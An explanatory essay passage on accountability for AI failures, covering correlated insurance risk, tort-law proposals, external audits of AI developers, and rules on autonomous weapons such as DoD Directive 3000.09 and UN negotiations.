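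Insurance spreads the cost of errors without requiring anyone to predict individual cases. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 cars, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a $50,000 claim. If the crashes are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, usually between 80 and 120, at an average total cost of $5 million. Now suppose the only danger is a faulty update that has a 1% chance a year of causing a $50,000 claim from every car at once. The average cost is still $5 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $500 million in a bad one. An insurer may be unwilling to cover the second risk even if it knows the probability exactly.

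Insurers have become cautious about errors that many copies of a model share. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The largest disasters could exceed what any company or insurer can pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would not be enough to deter companies from risking them. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of such a disaster. Courts would have to estimate how close an accident came to a catastrophe, which is at least as hard as forecasting rare failures.

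An external audit can establish what a developer could have known before release. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the audits must cover.

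Auditors can judge only what a company lets them see. Anthropic let METR publish critical reviews of its risk reports, which is an encouraging precedent. An audit could also help a court decide, years later, whether a failure was foreseeable. If the auditor warned of that kind of failure, the developer cannot say it was unforeseeable, while a thorough audit that found no sign of it would support that defence. Some developers might therefore prefer not to look too closely. Judging a company by what it should have known, or by what anyone could have discovered, reduces that temptation.

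### Autonomous weapons

The responsibility gap is most disturbing when a weapon can select its own targets. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that if an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, it may be unfair to hold the programmer or the commander responsible and meaningless to punish the machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. The usual reply is that a commander who uses a weapon without knowing what it will do is to blame for using it.

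Military rules mostly follow the second view and try to make the weapon predictable enough for someone to answer for it. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must show that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and place limits its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions. Those limits are a kind of operating envelope. If machine learning changes how the system operates, the system must be tested again.

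Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It argues that a commander who cannot foresee a weapon's effects cannot judge whether an attack will spare civilians, as the laws of war require.

No treaty contains such a rule yet. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The drafters will have to decide how predictable a weapon must be, and in what conditions. Results from a test range may not hold on a battlefield where the enemy is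 trying to make the weapon fail.
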